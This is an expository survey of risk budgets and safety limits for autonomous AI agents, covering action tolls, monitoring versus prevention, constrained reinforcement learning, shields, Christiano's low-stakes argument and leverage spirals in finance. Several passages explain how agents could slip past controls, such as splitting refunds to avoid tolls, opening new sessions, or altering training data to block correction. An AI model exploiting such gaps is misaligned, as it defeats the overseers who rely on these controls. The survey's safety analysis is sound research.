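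Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a related example, in which earlier successes are evidence about later ones. Suppose that an attack takes two steps, and that every attempt succeeds in 1% of campaigns and fails in the rest. Each step on its own has a 1% chance of success. The chance that both succeed is also 1%, because an agent that has passed the first step is certain to pass the second. Multiplying the two chances, as if the steps were independent, would give one in 10,000.

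### Agents that authorise other agents

Without a shared budget, the danger depends heavily on how often agents pass on their authority. Wang studies a tree in which each agent with authority causes a catastrophe with probability *p* and gives authority to a random number of others. This number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for random counts, with mean *R*. The tree has no maximum size, and all random events in it are independent.

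The tree avoids catastrophe only if the first agent causes none and no child's subtree contains one. If *x* is the total risk, this gives

$$1-x=(1-p)\,e^{-Rx}.$$

Solving the equation for two values of *p* gives three very different patterns.

| Authorised children per agent (*R*) | Total risk if *p* is 1 in 10,000 | Total risk if *p* is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.14% |
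| 1.5 | 58% | 58% |

With an average of half a child per agent, the tree has two agents on average, so the total risk is about 2*p* and falls in proportion to *p*. With an average of exactly one child, every tree eventually dies out, but a few grow very large first. The total risk is then about √(2*p*), so reducing *p* a hundredfold reduces the total risk only tenfold. With an average of 1.5 children, there is a 58% chance that the tree never dies out. If it never does, it contains infinitely many agents, and one of them will eventually cause a catastrophe, however small *p* is.

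The threshold depends only on the number of children with authority. An agent can create three sandboxed helpers and stay below it as long as, on average, fewer than one of the three receives authority.

Real trees are finite, so the 58% floor doesn't apply, but the risk can still be high. With 1.5 authorised children per agent and a *p* of one in 10,000, the total risk is about 1.7% for a tree that stops after ten generations of descendants and about 39% after twenty. Reducing *p* does help in a finite tree, and at one in a million the 39% falls to about 1%. A depth limit is therefore useful, but as Wang points out, it doesn't guarantee any particular level of risk. The independence assumption also matters, because a common shock, such as a defect in every agent, sets a minimum total risk that no change in *R* can lower. The shared budget relies on neither assumption, as long as its charges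 already allow for such defects.

### Pricing actions against a reserve

Wang's budget is measured in probability and treats every catastrophe alike, but a company may prefer to measure risk in money. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, puts a price, or toll, on each action. The toll is the risk of taking the action minus the risk of a fixed, safer alternative, such as saving an email as a draft instead of sending it. The contract names the alternative in advance so that the operator can't choose one that makes the toll look small. If what remains of a reserve covers a cautious estimate of the toll, a gate runs the action and deducts the estimate from the reserve. Otherwise, it blocks the action, substitutes the safer one or asks a person.

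If every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, the true tolls of all the actions that ran can't add up to more than the reserve. Chen assumes that all the estimates are high enough at once with a stated probability, say 95%, and the guarantee then holds with the same probability. But Chen notes that common methods for calibrating such estimates generally stop working when the agent's choices depend on the estimates.

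The guarantee limits the sum of the tolls, and what that means for catastrophe depends on how the formula weighs large losses. Chen mostly uses a measure called entropic risk,

$$\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln E\bigl[e^{\gamma L}\bigr],$$

where *L* is the loss and a higher *γ* gives more weight to extreme outcomes. Take an action with a one in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million, and an alternative that loses nothing. The average loss is $1,000. With *γ* at 10⁻⁷ per dollar the toll is about $1,700, and a $10,000 reserve would let five such actions through. With *γ* at 10⁻⁶ it is about $1.16 million, and the reserve would let through none. In the lenient case the company has kept within its $10,000 budget while accepting a 0.05% chance of losing at least $10 million. That may be a perfectly good bargain, but it isn't a $10,000 limit on losses.

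Chen's method addresses one weakness of ordinary caps. The toll can depend on the running total of exposure, so that the charge for an action that raises the total from *E* to *E*′ is *Φ*(*E*′) − *Φ*(*E*), where *Φ* is an increasing function. The intermediate terms cancel when the charges are added up, so ten refunds of $100 incur the same total charge as one of $1,000. This works only within a single account that records all ten. An agent that can open new sessions or act through another company may still escape the higher charges.

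In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen implements the gate but gives up some of that protection, because small refunds carry no toll and an agent can avoid it by splitting a large refund into small ones. Chen also found that the reserve needed to release half of an agent's authority varied 22-fold across four test settings, so a company can't assume that a reserve set for one kind of work will suit another. Mohammadi's irreversibility budget is a similar approach that uses a single account for the whole fleet.

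### Estimating very small risks

All these budgets depend on knowing whether an action's risk is one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out how much testing it takes to know this. Its "execution budget" is the number of test runs a company needs before it can approve a change to an agent, not a limit on what the agent may do once it is live.

Suppose the true chance of harm per run is *q* and the company wants to show that it is below *q**. It accepts a chance *α* of approving an unsafe agent and a chance *β* of failing to approve this one. Live testing then takes, on average, at least

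$$\frac{\mathrm{kl}(1-\beta,\alpha)}{\mathrm{kl}(q,q^*)}$$

independent runs, where kl(*x*, *y*) = *x* ln(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*)) measures how easily data can tell two probabilities apart. For a limit of one in 10,000, a true risk of half that, an *α* of 5% and a *β* of 10%, the answer is about 155,000 runs.

A company can save effort by reusing its old logs to test gates, which refuse risky commands and let the agent try something else. The old logs contain no such refusals, so Zhao and colleagues restored the agent's environment to each point where a gate would have refused a command and ran the agent from there. For two gates, this method took half as many calls to the agent as a live test and led to the same decisions about which gate to approve.

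But restored runs can differ from live ones. If the difference could shift the chance of harm by as much as the gap between the true risk and the limit, no number of reruns can show whether the true risk is below the limit. In the example, that gap is one in 20,000. In four comparisons, Zhao and colleagues found that the live harm rate was between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points higher than they had predicted from reruns. That is good accuracy for their gates, which had harm rates of 3% to 29%, but an error of even 0.1 percentage points is ten times a limit of one in 10,000.

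The mathematics of risk budgets is much sounder than the numbers that go into them. Budgets are most credible when the risk of an action follows from something a company can verify, such as the agent not having a password, and least credible when the company relies on a monitor's estimate that a catastrophe is very unlikely.

### Monitoring and irreversible actions

Nagaraj and Lee prove a stronger result, that no amount of monitoring can lower the risk of an irreversible event and that only preventive measures can, such as removing the agent's ability to take the action.

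Nagaraj and Lee model a single agent. In the worst scenario they consider, it makes an irreversible transfer in 0.59% of sessions, losing at least $50,000 each time. Without prevention, the 99% expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions) is then at least $50,000 × 0.59, or about $30,000, whatever the company spends on review or recovery. The company's limit is $2,500, so they conclude that it has to prevent the transfers.

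The theorem assumes that review cannot intercept the transfer. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge this and say that if review blocks a fraction *q* of such transfers, the bound is multiplied by 1 − *q*. Blocking 90% would bring it down to about $3,000. But their simulated transfers were often much larger than $50,000 and gave an expected shortfall of about $148,000. Review would have to block more than 98% of them to bring the expected shortfall below $2,500. In this example, monitoring reduces the risk a great deal but still isn't enough.

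Their version for agents under continuous supervision has a similar gap. If irreversible events arrive at a constant rate *Λ*, the chance of at least one by time *T* is

$$1-e^{-\Lambda T},$$

and Nagaraj and Lee prove that this is the same for every monitoring policy. But they also assume that nothing a monitor does can change *Λ*, and the result follows almost immediately from that. Their argument for the assumption is that an irreversible action takes no time, so a monitor that reacts to it always reacts too late.

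That is true of a monitor that responds only to the catastrophe itself, but one that detects earlier signs of trouble can shut the agent down first. In the competing-hazards model, a monitor that stops a run with a probability of 0.9% per step has the same effect as an agent that stops itself. If the escape risk is 0.1% per step, the monitor keeps the total risk at or below 10%, however long the run. A monitor can also check an action before it takes effect, as Wang's governor and Chen's gate do. Nagaraj and Lee classify confirmation steps and settlement delays as prevention because they change what the agent can do. That definition makes their claim much less surprising. An alert that arrives after a transfer has gone through can't reverse it, but delaying the transfer by an hour gives a reviewer the chance to stop it.

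Even so, the paper's simulation shows why a company shouldn't rely too heavily on review. In the simulation, unlike in the theorem, reviewers can stop irreversible transfers, and they block 90% of the harmful actions they review. But they can't review every action, and about 0.066% of sessions still end in a catastrophe. At that rate, a company with a million sessions a year would have about 660 catastrophes.

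## Safety limits on an agent that acts and learns over time

Most of the earlier examples used payments that were all alike. But one action often affects what the next one can do, and an agent that learns also changes its own behaviour. Researchers in reinforcement learning and control theory study when limits on single steps keep such an agent safe in the long run.

### Learning under a cost limit

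In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. It then receives a reward, a number that measures how well it did, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and training changes the policy to raise the total reward. A shop's purchasing agent rewarded only for profit may well learn to gamble with the shop's cash.

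A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each action and a limit on the total cost. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form, which goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman:

$$\max_\pi\; E\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad E\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Bigr] \le d.$$

Here *π* is the policy, *r*_*t* and *c*_*t* are the reward and the cost at step *t*, and *d* is the limit. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards and costs count for less. "Markov" means the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

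Because the limit applies to the average cost, the best policy may exceed it on some days. Suppose a cautious buying strategy costs nothing, a bold one earns more but costs $200 a day, and the limit is $100 a day. The best permitted policy is to toss a coin each morning and use the bold strategy on heads. This meets the limit on average but costs $200 on about half the days. Altman showed that optimal policies may need to randomise in this way.

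Many training methods enforce the limit by multiplying each action's cost by a weight and subtracting the result from the reward. The weight rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under. The agent can therefore exceed the limit until the weight has settled. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that methods for total limits usually aim for safety only once training has finished, while methods for step limits usually aim for it during training too. This difference matters a lot for an agent that learns while handling real money.

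### Step limits and total limits

A limit on the loss at each step and a limit on the expected total loss do not imply each other. As with the refunds, an agent that can lose at most $100 per step can still lose $100,000 over 1,000 steps. If the expected total loss is instead limited to $1,000, an agent with a one in 1,000 chance of losing $1 million in a single step is within the limit, because its average loss is $1,000, even though that single loss would be 10,000 times the $100 step limit.

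A step limit does imply a total limit if the run is short enough or the discounting is strong enough. If no step costs more than *τ*, then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_t \le T\tau \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_t \le \frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a loss limit of $100 per step and a discount factor *γ* of 0.99, the total discounted loss can't exceed $10,000, however long the agent runs. Without discounting, the total loss over an endless run has no bound, because losses of $100 a step eventually exceed any sum.

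The discounted bound offers less assurance than it seems to, because it holds only by giving later losses almost no weight. At a *γ* of 0.99, a loss of $1 million at step 1,000 adds $43 to the discounted total. Discounting makes sense for an investor who prefers money now, but using it as a safety measure rewards an agent for delaying damage.

*MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training robot hands, points out that the policies permitted by a step limit and those permitted by a total limit generally overlap only in part. A step limit *τ* is enough to guarantee a discounted total limit *d* if *τ* is at most (1 − *γ*)*d*, where *γ* is the discount factor. The paper uses a *γ* of 0.998, a total limit of 35 and a step limit of 1. That step limit guarantees only a discounted total of at most 500, and it would have to be at most 0.07 to guarantee 35. The paper therefore enforces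 both limits. On two simulated tasks, enforcing only the total limit led to more violations of the step limit, since a brief violation adds little to the total. Enforcing only the step limit avoided those violations but made learning slower and less steady.

For some harms, the company cares only about whether the agent ever enters an unsafe state, not about either total. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that limiting this probability isn't equivalent to limiting expected total cost. Suppose an agent becomes unsafe in 1% of runs and then stays unsafe for 500 steps, for an average of five unsafe steps per run. An agent that is unsafe for five steps in every run has the same average. By the union bound, keeping the average number of unsafe steps to at most 0.01 per run would keep the chance of any unsafe step to at most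 1%, but it would also rule out the first agent, which already meets that 1% limit.

Mestres and colleagues trained policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone under a limit on this probability. They proved that violations stay small throughout training if each update uses enough trial runs, but the confidence level of this guarantee falls in proportion to the number of updates. They acknowledge that the robot experiments didn't meet all the assumptions of the proof.

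### A step limit that follows the budget

A total limit can be turned into step limits exactly, provided that the step limits can change. Wachi and colleagues state that the total cost stays within the budget if and only if no step costs more than what remains of the budget at that point. This requires that costs are never negative, because otherwise the agent could go over the budget and later negative costs could bring the total back within it.

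An agent could still use up the whole budget on its first action. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, spreads the budget over the remaining steps instead. If the budget is *B*, the agent has already used *C*_*t*, and the run lasts *T* steps, the limit at step *t* is

$$\tau_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t}.$$

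If an agent has a loss budget of $10,000 for 100 payments, the first payment may lose at most $100. If it loses nothing, the second may lose $10,000/99, or about $101. Tomashevskiy designed the method for driving, where loss measures how close the car gets to other vehicles. The method also multiplies the limit by a factor that falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the agent proposes an action whose predicted loss is over the limit, the system substitutes a safer one.

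This keeps the total loss within the budget, because with *n* steps left the agent can use at most one *n*th of what remains. Tomashevskiy's proof makes a stronger assumption, that the step limits add up to no more than the budget. In fact they can add up to more, about $52,000 for an agent that never loses anything, but the total loss still stays within the $10,000 budget.

For an agent that obeys the limit, the formula keeps the limit the same or raises it as the agent uses up its budget, although Tomashevskiy describes it as tightening. Such an agent never takes more than its share, so the amount left per remaining step doesn't fall. If every payment loses $100, the limit stays at $100. After 50 payments without a loss it is $200, and after 99 it is the entire $10,000. Only the traffic factor, or an action that costs more than predicted, can lower it. A company that can't afford a $10,000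 loss on the last payment should also keep a fixed cap and apply whichever limit is lower.

Tomashevskiy's method reduced the average collision rate in four simulated driving tasks to 0.7%, from 8.2% for the same agent without any safety system. A fixed step limit might have reduced it nearly as much. In the merging task, the unprotected agent's collision rates in two traffic conditions, 12.31% and 19.92%, have the same numerical values as its minimum distances from other cars in those conditions. This looks like a copying error, so some of the figures need checking.

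The guarantee also requires that a substitute action with a low enough loss always be available. A payment agent can decline to pay, but a car that is already too close to the one in front may have no such action left.

### Rules that always leave a safe move

Suppose a shop has $10,000 in its account and wants to keep $2,000 in reserve for wages. If it limits its agent to $100 per withdrawal and no money comes in, the agent can reach the reserve after 80 withdrawals and empty the account after 100. If the shop instead forbids any withdrawal that would leave less than $2,000, the agent could take out $8,000 at once, but it could never withdraw the reserve, however many withdrawals it made.

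The second rule works because it depends on the state, here the balance, as well as the size of the action. The account starts above the reserve and no withdrawal can take it below, so by induction it never falls below the reserve. The rule also ensures that total withdrawals, however many there are, never exceed total deposits by more than $8,000, which the $100 limit could not do.

The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) defines the general terms. A set of states is forward invariant under a policy if an agent that starts in the set and follows the policy stays in the set. The set is control invariant if every state in it has at least one action that keeps the agent inside. The shop's rule also needs control invariance, and has it because the agent can always withdraw nothing.

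Doing nothing isn't always safe, though. Suppose the balance is $2,600 and $500 in rent is due tomorrow. Withdrawing $300 today leaves $2,300, which is above the $2,000 reserve, but tomorrow the balance will drop to $1,800 whatever the agent does. The agent therefore has to keep at least $2,500 in the account until the rent is paid.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) builds this foresight into its definition of a safe action. An action is safe only if its cost is within the step limit and every state it might lead to also has a safe action. The definition starts at the last step, where only the cost matters, and works backwards. A step limit alone lacks the second condition, so it permits an action that is within the limit but leads to a state where every action exceeds it.

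A shield applies such a rule while the agent runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a module that changes or rejects unsafe actions before they take effect. Engineers first work out the region of states from which some strategy can keep the system safe, and the shield then permits exactly the actions that stay in that region. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sketches a proof that such a shield blocks an action only if no strategy could guarantee safety afterwards. If the agent is still learning, its training should use the action that took effect, not the one it proposed, because otherwise it will learn from events that never happened.

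For robots and vehicles, whose states vary continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function *h* of the state that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it isn't. For the shop, *h* could be the balance minus $2,000. The agent may take an action only if

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,h(x_t),$$

where *x*_*t* is the state at step *t* and *λ* is a number above 0 and at most 1. If *h* is zero or more now, the right-hand side is too, so *h* is still zero or more at the next step. The induction is the same as before.

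With *λ* at 1, this is the reserve rule. With *λ* at 0.1, the agent may use only a tenth of the money above the reserve at each step, which is $800 at first, then $720, then $648. This one condition limits each withdrawal and sets a lasting limit on their total. If the agent asks for $1,000 at the start, the filter changes the request as little as possible and pays out $800.

A barrier function, like a cap, protects only the quantity it is defined on. An agent could keep the balance above $2,000 by taking out an expensive loan, even though the loan would make the shop poorer.

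### Wrong models and shared accounts

The filter has to predict the next state, and the induction fails if the prediction is too optimistic. If the account shows $2,300 but a $250 card charge hasn't cleared, a $100 withdrawal will leave the balance below the reserve once the charge clears.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) describes the usual remedy, a safety margin. The predicted value of *h*, minus a margin *m*, must satisfy the barrier condition. As long as the error never exceeds the margin, the true value satisfies it too. But a margin can leave the filter with no action it can permit. With *λ* at 0.1 and a margin of $200, the condition fails whenever there is less than $2,000 above the reserve, even if the agent withdraws nothing. The guarantee then lapses while the shop still has plenty of money.

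No margin is large enough if random disturbances have no maximum size. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that a system with such disturbances is certain to leave any bounded safe set eventually. The paper therefore puts an upper limit on the probability that the system leaves within a stated number of steps.

Shields that use probabilities have a similar problem, because someone has to estimate them from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) showed that a shield built on single best estimates can exceed its permitted risk. The paper's own shield uses a range for each probability that contains the true value with high confidence, and assumes the worst value in the range. It gives the agent a violation budget, which is the chance of breaking the safety rule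 that the agent is still allowed. An action is permitted if, in the worst case, the average budget needed at the next step is no more than the current budget.

For example, suppose the budget is 1% and an action has at most a 10% chance of leading to a risky situation. The agent could assign a budget of 10% to the risky situation and nothing to the others, because 10% of 10% is 1%. Wang's scheme would deduct the charge whatever happened next. Assigning the budget to the situations where the agent needs it wastes less of it, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield permits every policy that is safe under the worst-case assumptions. But their method requires data on every transition that matters for safety, which is feasible to collect for a simulated robot but much harder for an agent that uses email and deals with a company's customers.

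The reserve rule can also fail when several agents use the same account, even if the model of the account is perfect. Suppose ten agents each read a balance of $2,150 at the same moment and each withdraw $100. Each agent predicts that $2,050 will remain, but the account ends up at $1,150.

A bank would prevent this by having a single gate check and deduct each withdrawal before considering the next. If the agents can't share a gate, each has to assume the worst about the others. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a simulated agent with a pursuer, computing a shield that works even if the pursuer makes its most dangerous moves. In the shop, an agent would have to assume that the nine others are each about to withdraw $100, so it could withdraw $100 only if the balance were at least $3,000. Even that works only if no agent withdraws twice before the others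 see the new balance. Kushwaha and colleagues describe limits that connect several learning agents as a young field with many open problems.

### Learning from low-stakes mistakes

Shields and barrier functions need someone to know in advance which actions are safe. An agent could instead learn this by making mistakes. Zuo and colleagues study an agent that learns the costs as it goes, and prove a bound on its total excess over the step limits. The bound grows roughly with the square root of the number of runs, so a hundred times as many runs makes it only about ten times as high. Staying below the limit at one step doesn't cancel an excess at another.

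In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano applied similar reasoning to AI systems in general. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about average behaviour over a long time. In such situations, developers can keep collecting data and retraining the system, and correct its behaviour before anything irreversible happens. Researchers who study how to oversee AI systems likewise distinguish harm concentrated in one act from harm spread over many.

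The argument compares an AI system with an aligned model, one that makes the decisions its developers would want. Let *U*_*t*(*y*) be the expected value of the outcome if the system makes decision *y* at step *t* and the aligned model makes every decision after that. If *y*_*t* is the system's actual decision and *y*\*_*t* is the aligned model's, then the system's total shortfall is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\bigr].$$

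To see why, we can start with the aligned model making all *T* decisions and hand them over to the system one by one. Each handover adds a loss equal to one term of the sum, and each starts from the result of the previous one, so the losses add up to the system's total shortfall against the aligned model. This shortfall is the system's regret, with the aligned model as the chosen standard.

If one decision can make a difference of at most *ρ*, the regret is at most *ρT*. That is just the cap multiplied by the number of actions. Learning can do better. For a class of mathematically simple problems, known as convex problems, standard training methods have a regret that grows only with √*T*, because the learner keeps adjusting to its errors. Christiano also allows for a delay of *k* decisions before new data can affect the system, and sets as the target a regret of

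$$O(\rho k\sqrt{T}),$$

where *O* means that the formula leaves out constant factors.

Suppose *ρ* is $100 and *k* is 1,000 decisions. Ignoring the constants, the target compares with the maximum loss as follows.

| Decisions (*T*) | Target regret (*ρk*√*T*) | Maximum loss (*ρT*) | Target as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| 100 million | $1 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
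| 10 billion | $10 billion | $1 trillion | 1% |

At a million decisions the bound is uninformative, since the system can't lose more than $100 million anyway. The share in the last column is *k*/√*T*, so the bound becomes useful only when *T* is well above *k*². Faster retraining helps a great deal. With a delay of 100 decisions, the target would be a tenth of the maximum at a million decisions. In every case the total loss still grows, but the average loss per decision shrinks.

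A company can't set *ρ* the way it sets a payment cap, because *ρ* includes all the losses that follow from a decision. If a $20 payment cancels the backup service, the shop may later lose its customer database. A command that alters the training data causes no immediate loss, but it may stop developers from correcting the system. If one such decision can lead to a $10 million loss, then *ρ* is $10 million, even if the agent isn't allowed to spend more than $100 at a time.

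If *ρ* really is $100, however, a shortfall of $10 million takes at least 100,000 bad decisions. With a delay of 1,000 decisions, developers would have around a hundred chances to retrain the system along the way. This protection is much stronger than a payment cap, and therefore much harder to verify.

### Objections to the low-stakes argument

The √*T* bound applies to convex problems, and training a neural network isn't one. Christiano replies that if training fails to find the best network, this should hurt an aligned model about as much as a misaligned one, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Christiano calls this argument heuristic but considers it consistent with experiments so far. The argument seems reasonable as a prediction about training, but it weakens the conclusion. A shop owner who replaces staff with an agent wants to know whether the agent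 does worse than the staff did, and the best model that training can find might also do worse than the staff.

Small decisions can also go wrong together, like the payments that shared a faulty model update. The bound allows for this because it doesn't assume that errors are independent. All 1,000 decisions made during one delay could be wrong, for a loss of up to $100,000. A harder case is when the total damage exceeds the sum of the individual losses. If a bank can survive any one bad loan but not 500, the loan that finally brings it down makes an enormous difference. Its *ρ* is very large, so the situation was never low-stakes. The low-stakes assumption therefore depends on the bank's whole position, not just the size of each loan.

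Continued retraining is also essential. An agent that performed well for years can do badly when conditions change, and the bound then depends on developers noticing and correcting the agent's mistakes. Developers may be able to judge only some decisions. If they check a random 1%, the bound on regret is a hundred times higher, and in the example above it would fall to a tenth of the maximum only after a trillion decisions.

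The objection that Christiano takes most seriously is that people may not understand what is going wrong. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in thousands of small steps, so no single decision could cause a disaster. But things could still get steadily worse if people couldn't tell which steps were harmful.

The bound assumes this problem does not arise, because it measures regret by the true value of each decision, which nobody can calculate exactly. In practice the system learns from people's judgements, and retraining corrects only the mistakes they recognise. If reviewers overlook $1 of harm in each decision, the agent could have no regret by their measure and still cost the shop $100 million over 100 million decisions.

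## Models in which risk limits change behaviour

The calculations so far take the possible loss from each action as given and add up the losses. But in a market, a firm may have to sell assets to stay within its risk limit, and the sale lowers the value of what other firms hold. Limits that make each firm safer can therefore raise the risk to the firms as a group.

### Forced selling

Suppose a fund holds assets of $100 and owes $90, so its own money, or equity, is $10. Its leverage (assets divided by equity) is 10, the most a rule allows. If prices fall by 1%, the assets are worth $99. The debt is still $90, so equity drops to $9. The fund may now hold only $90 of assets, so it has to sell $9 worth. In general, a fund at a leverage limit of *λ* has to sell *λ* − 1 percent of its assets for each 1% that prices fall.

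One fund's sale barely moves the price, but if many funds hold the same asset under the same limit, they all sell at once. If their sales push the price down by more than the initial 1%, the larger fall triggers more sales, and the cycle continues. Whether this happens depends on how far the price drops for every $1 that each fund sells.

| Price drop per $1 sold by each fund | Total price fall | Each fund's final assets | Each fund's final equity |
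|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $90 | $9 |
| 0.05% | 1.7% | $83 | $8.30 |
| 0.10% | 4.1% | $65 | $6.50 |
| 0.15% | 9.3% | $35 | $3.50 |

In the last row, the initial 1% fall leads to further falls of 1.35%, 1.64% and 1.72%. Later falls are smaller because the funds have less left to sell. By the end each fund has lost 65% of its equity, although it went back under its limit after every fall.

The loop also operates when prices rise. *Chaos and Synchronization in Financial Leverages Dynamics* (Ioffredi, Marmi and Tanzi, 2026) gives an example in which a 1% gain lifts a bank's assets from 100 to 101 and its equity from 10 to 11, so its leverage drops to about 9.2. A bank that wants to keep its leverage at 10 borrows more to buy assets, which raises the price again.

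Limits based on value-at-risk add a second loop, because the leverage they permit falls as measured volatility rises. If volatility doubles, the permitted leverage halves, so the fund with $9 of equity may hold only $45 of assets and has to sell $54 instead of $9.

### Prices under value-at-risk limits

Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2004), in *The impact of risk regulation on price dynamics*, simulated a market with and without value-at-risk limits, using an equilibrium model in which prices adjust until every asset has a holder. With the limits, prices were lower on average and more volatile, and the market was less liquid, meaning that trades moved prices more. All these effects were strongest in crises. An earlier paper, *Asset Price Dynamics with Value-at-Risk Constrained Traders*, reports that price slumps were deeper and lasted longer with the limits. Simulations like these show that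 limits can make a market less stable, but not how large the effect is in a real market.

Limits of this kind can look harmless to a regulator who judges them by calm years. *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) models a market in which outside news alone would give prices a volatility of 40% a year. While financial firms have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks and volatility stays below 40%. Once losses have used up much of that capital, the limits force firms to sell, and volatility climbs far above 40%. Unrelated assets then fall together, because the same firms are selling all of them. The firms in the model don't mind risk, so they sell only because of the limits.

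Zigrand and Danielsson (2001), in *What happens when you regulate risk*, found that value-at-risk limits made one kind of systemic crisis less likely but also amplified price falls. Danielsson and Zigrand (2007), in *Equilibrium Asset Pricing with Systemic Risk*, explain how such a crisis arises. In their model, businesses may suddenly need cash and ask shareholders for it in proportion to their shares. The boldest investors have borrowed to buy shares and have little cash to give. If the shortfall is too large, all production collapses. Each investor is too small to affect the outcome, so nobody holds back cash to prevent it.

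The limits make the boldest regulated investors buy fewer shares and borrow less. Unregulated investors buy some of the shares instead, but they pay lower prices and so have more cash left. The chance of a collapse falls, but prices become more volatile, and money flowing out of the market lowers prices more than the same amount flowing in raises them.

If every investor is regulated, the market can also stop working. Suppose ten banks may each carry at most $100 million of risk and the assets for sale carry $1.1 billion. The banks can take on only $1 billion between them, so some assets will go unsold at any price. Danielsson and Zigrand therefore argue that very strict limits must exempt some investors. They also show that if a collapse is bad enough, tightening the limits improves welfare, but only up to a point.

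Investors in the model trade once, before the call for cash, and can't sell afterwards, so the collapse isn't a selling spiral. The model gives good reason to think that limits prevent crises caused by too much borrowing, but we can't use it to judge whether they prevent more crises than forced selling causes.

### Why firms still need limits

Without a limit, a fund could run at a leverage of 30, and a 3.4% fall in prices would wipe it out. Its lenders would probably sell whatever was left, so forced sales can happen even without a limit. A strict limit also weakens the spiral once funds have adjusted to it. At a leverage of 5, a 1% fall forces a fund to sell 4% of its assets, compared with 29% at a leverage of 30.

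Most of the damage comes from funds that sit exactly at their limit. A fund with a leverage limit of 10 that stays at 8 can take a price fall of about 2.8% before it has to sell anything. Regulators could also give funds more time to get back under a limit, though weak funds would then stay exposed for longer. The models therefore support setting limits with some slack and monitoring total risk, but they give little reason to drop limits on individual firms.

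### Banks that measure risk in the same way

Earlier models of this feedback mostly had a single bank, or banks that were all alike. Ioffredi and colleagues let banks differ in size and in memory, meaning the weight that a bank's estimate of volatility gives to the past instead of the latest prices. A single bank's leverage *λ* changes from one period to the next according to

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_{t+1}^2} = \frac{\omega}{\lambda_t^2} + (1-\omega)\left(\frac{\alpha\gamma s}{1+\gamma-\lambda_t}\right)^2.$$

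Here *ω* is the memory, between 0 and 1, *α* is the strictness of the value-at-risk limit, *γ* is the market's liquidity and *s* is the volatility from outside news. The left-hand side is proportional to the bank's new estimate of variance. The first term on the right carries over the old estimate, and the second is the latest variance, which grows with leverage because the bank's own trades amplify price moves.

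Banks are unstable when they estimate risk from a short memory of past prices. Calm prices lead them to borrow more, the borrowing makes prices volatile, and they cut back sharply. Their leverage can keep swinging indefinitely, even chaotically, although the volatility of outside news stays constant. Two banks with the same memory borrow and cut back together, whatever their sizes. If their memories differ and one bank is far larger, the larger bank's memory determines whether both are stable, so the small bank can't escape the swings by using a longer memory. A longer memory also makes a bank slower to notice a real rise in risk.

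In this model, leverage can become unstable when markets are quiet enough to permit extreme borrowing. With the values used in the simulations, the formula gives a steady leverage of about 81, which is stable only if *ω* is above roughly 0.6. If outside news is ten times as volatile, the steady leverage falls to about 29 and is stable for any *ω*. A simple leverage ceiling of 10 would prevent the swings.

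### Diversification that makes banks alike

Banks can also become alike by diversifying. Suppose there are two assets whose losses are independent, and each has a 10% chance of losing 60% of its value in a given year and a 1% chance of losing everything. A bank fails if it loses more than 40% of its portfolio. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each has an 11% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1.2%. If each splits its money equally between the two assets, its chance of failing drops to 3%. But the two banks now hold the same portfolio, so the chance that both fail rises from 1.2% to 3%.

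Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011), in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, study the tension between what's best for each bank and what's best for the system. The two may differ because the damage tends to grow faster than the number of banks that fail together. In the example, a regulator who wants to minimise the expected damage should prefer the specialised banks only if a double failure does more than 11 times as much damage as a single one.

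Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators encourage banks to diversify in different ways. With four such assets, each of two banks could hold its own pair. Each bank would still have a 3% chance of failing, but the chance of both failing would be only 0.09%. However, it is difficult to find enough assets that are truly independent.

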